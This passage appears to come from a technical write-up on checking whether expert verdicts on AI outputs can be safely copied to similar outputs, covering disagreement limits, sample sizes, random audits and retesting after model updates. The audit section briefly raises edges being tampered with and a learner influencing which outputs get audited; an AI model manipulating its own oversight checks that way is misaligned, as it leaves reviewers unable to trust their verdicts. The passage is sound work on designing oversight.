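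A low disagreement rate means little when failures are rare. If 0.5 percent of outputs fail, two unrelated outputs disagree only about 1 percent of the time, so meeting a 1 percent limit on disagreement doesn't show that similarity helps predict the verdict. The operator should compare neighbouring pairs with random ones and also review the neighbours of known failures. If those neighbours fail no more often than other outputs, the edges are useless for finding failures.

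The limit also applies only to the average over the whole graph, whereas the regret bounds for copied verdicts need ε to hold for every pair of neighbours. With 20 groups, 300 pairs allow only 15 per group. Even if all 15 pairs agree, the disagreement rate in that group could still be as high as 18 percent. A limit of 1 percent for each group would take 6,000 pairs. It seems sensible to concentrate the extra pairs on groups where a wrong pass would do the most harm.

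Some pairs will get different verdicts only because reviewers are inconsistent. In Ricco and colleagues' validation, two annotators who judged the same 200 responses agreed on 94 percent of them. At that rate, two reviewers would disagree on about 18 of 300 pairs even if both outputs in each pair were identical. A third expert can settle the disagreements. Alternatively, one expert can judge both outputs, as long as they are unmarked and separated by other work, because an expert who sees them side by side may repeat the first verdict out of habit.

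**The random audit** can catch problems that the pairs can miss, such as a small group of bad outputs connected to a good one in the graph. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) uses this kind of check as the first step of a proof. About (1/γ) ln(1/p) random labels are enough to detect, with probability 1 − p, a bad set that makes up at least a fraction γ of the graph. For γ = 1 percent and p = 5 percent, this is again 300 labels. The check works even if someone has tampered with the edges, because it doesn't use them. For the same reason, the learner must not influence which outputs the audit selects. The audit would use about half a percent of the 55,000 reviews budgeted in the earlier example.

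Cutting edges works best by type, because the operator can test only a small share of individual edges. Types could be "same answer in different words", "same policy" or a band of embedding distances. Testing ten types at 95 percent confidence gives up to a 40 percent chance that at least one limit is too low. Raising the confidence to 99.5 percent for each type reduces that chance to at most 5 percent, but requires 528 clean pairs per type instead of about 300. Cutting edges slows learning only moderately. If each of the three groups on graph A were split in two, α would rise from 3 to 6, and √(αT) over 10,000 rounds would rise from 173 to 245.

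When similarity is a matter of degree, the operator can use data to choose the cut-off. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method that combines expert labels with cheap ones, such as those from a model or a simple heuristic. Verdicts copied from reviewed outputs would qualify as cheap labels, with the distance to the nearest reviewed output as the measure of uncertainty. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) explains that the method uses a small number of expert labels to set an uncertainty threshold. Items below the threshold keep their cheap label, and experts label the rest. With a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, the average error over the whole dataset stays below a chosen level. The guarantee doesn't apply to each group separately, so the cheap labels could still be wrong for every reply about one rare drug.

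The developers need to repeat the test after an update, because the update can change which outputs resemble each other and which of them are good. The new test needs fresh pairs from the updated model, because if the developers trained on the verdicts from the previous test, those outputs may have improved while their neighbours have not. With 300 pairs and an audit of 300, one round of testing takes at most 900 reviews, or 600 if the experts have already reviewed one output in each new pair.
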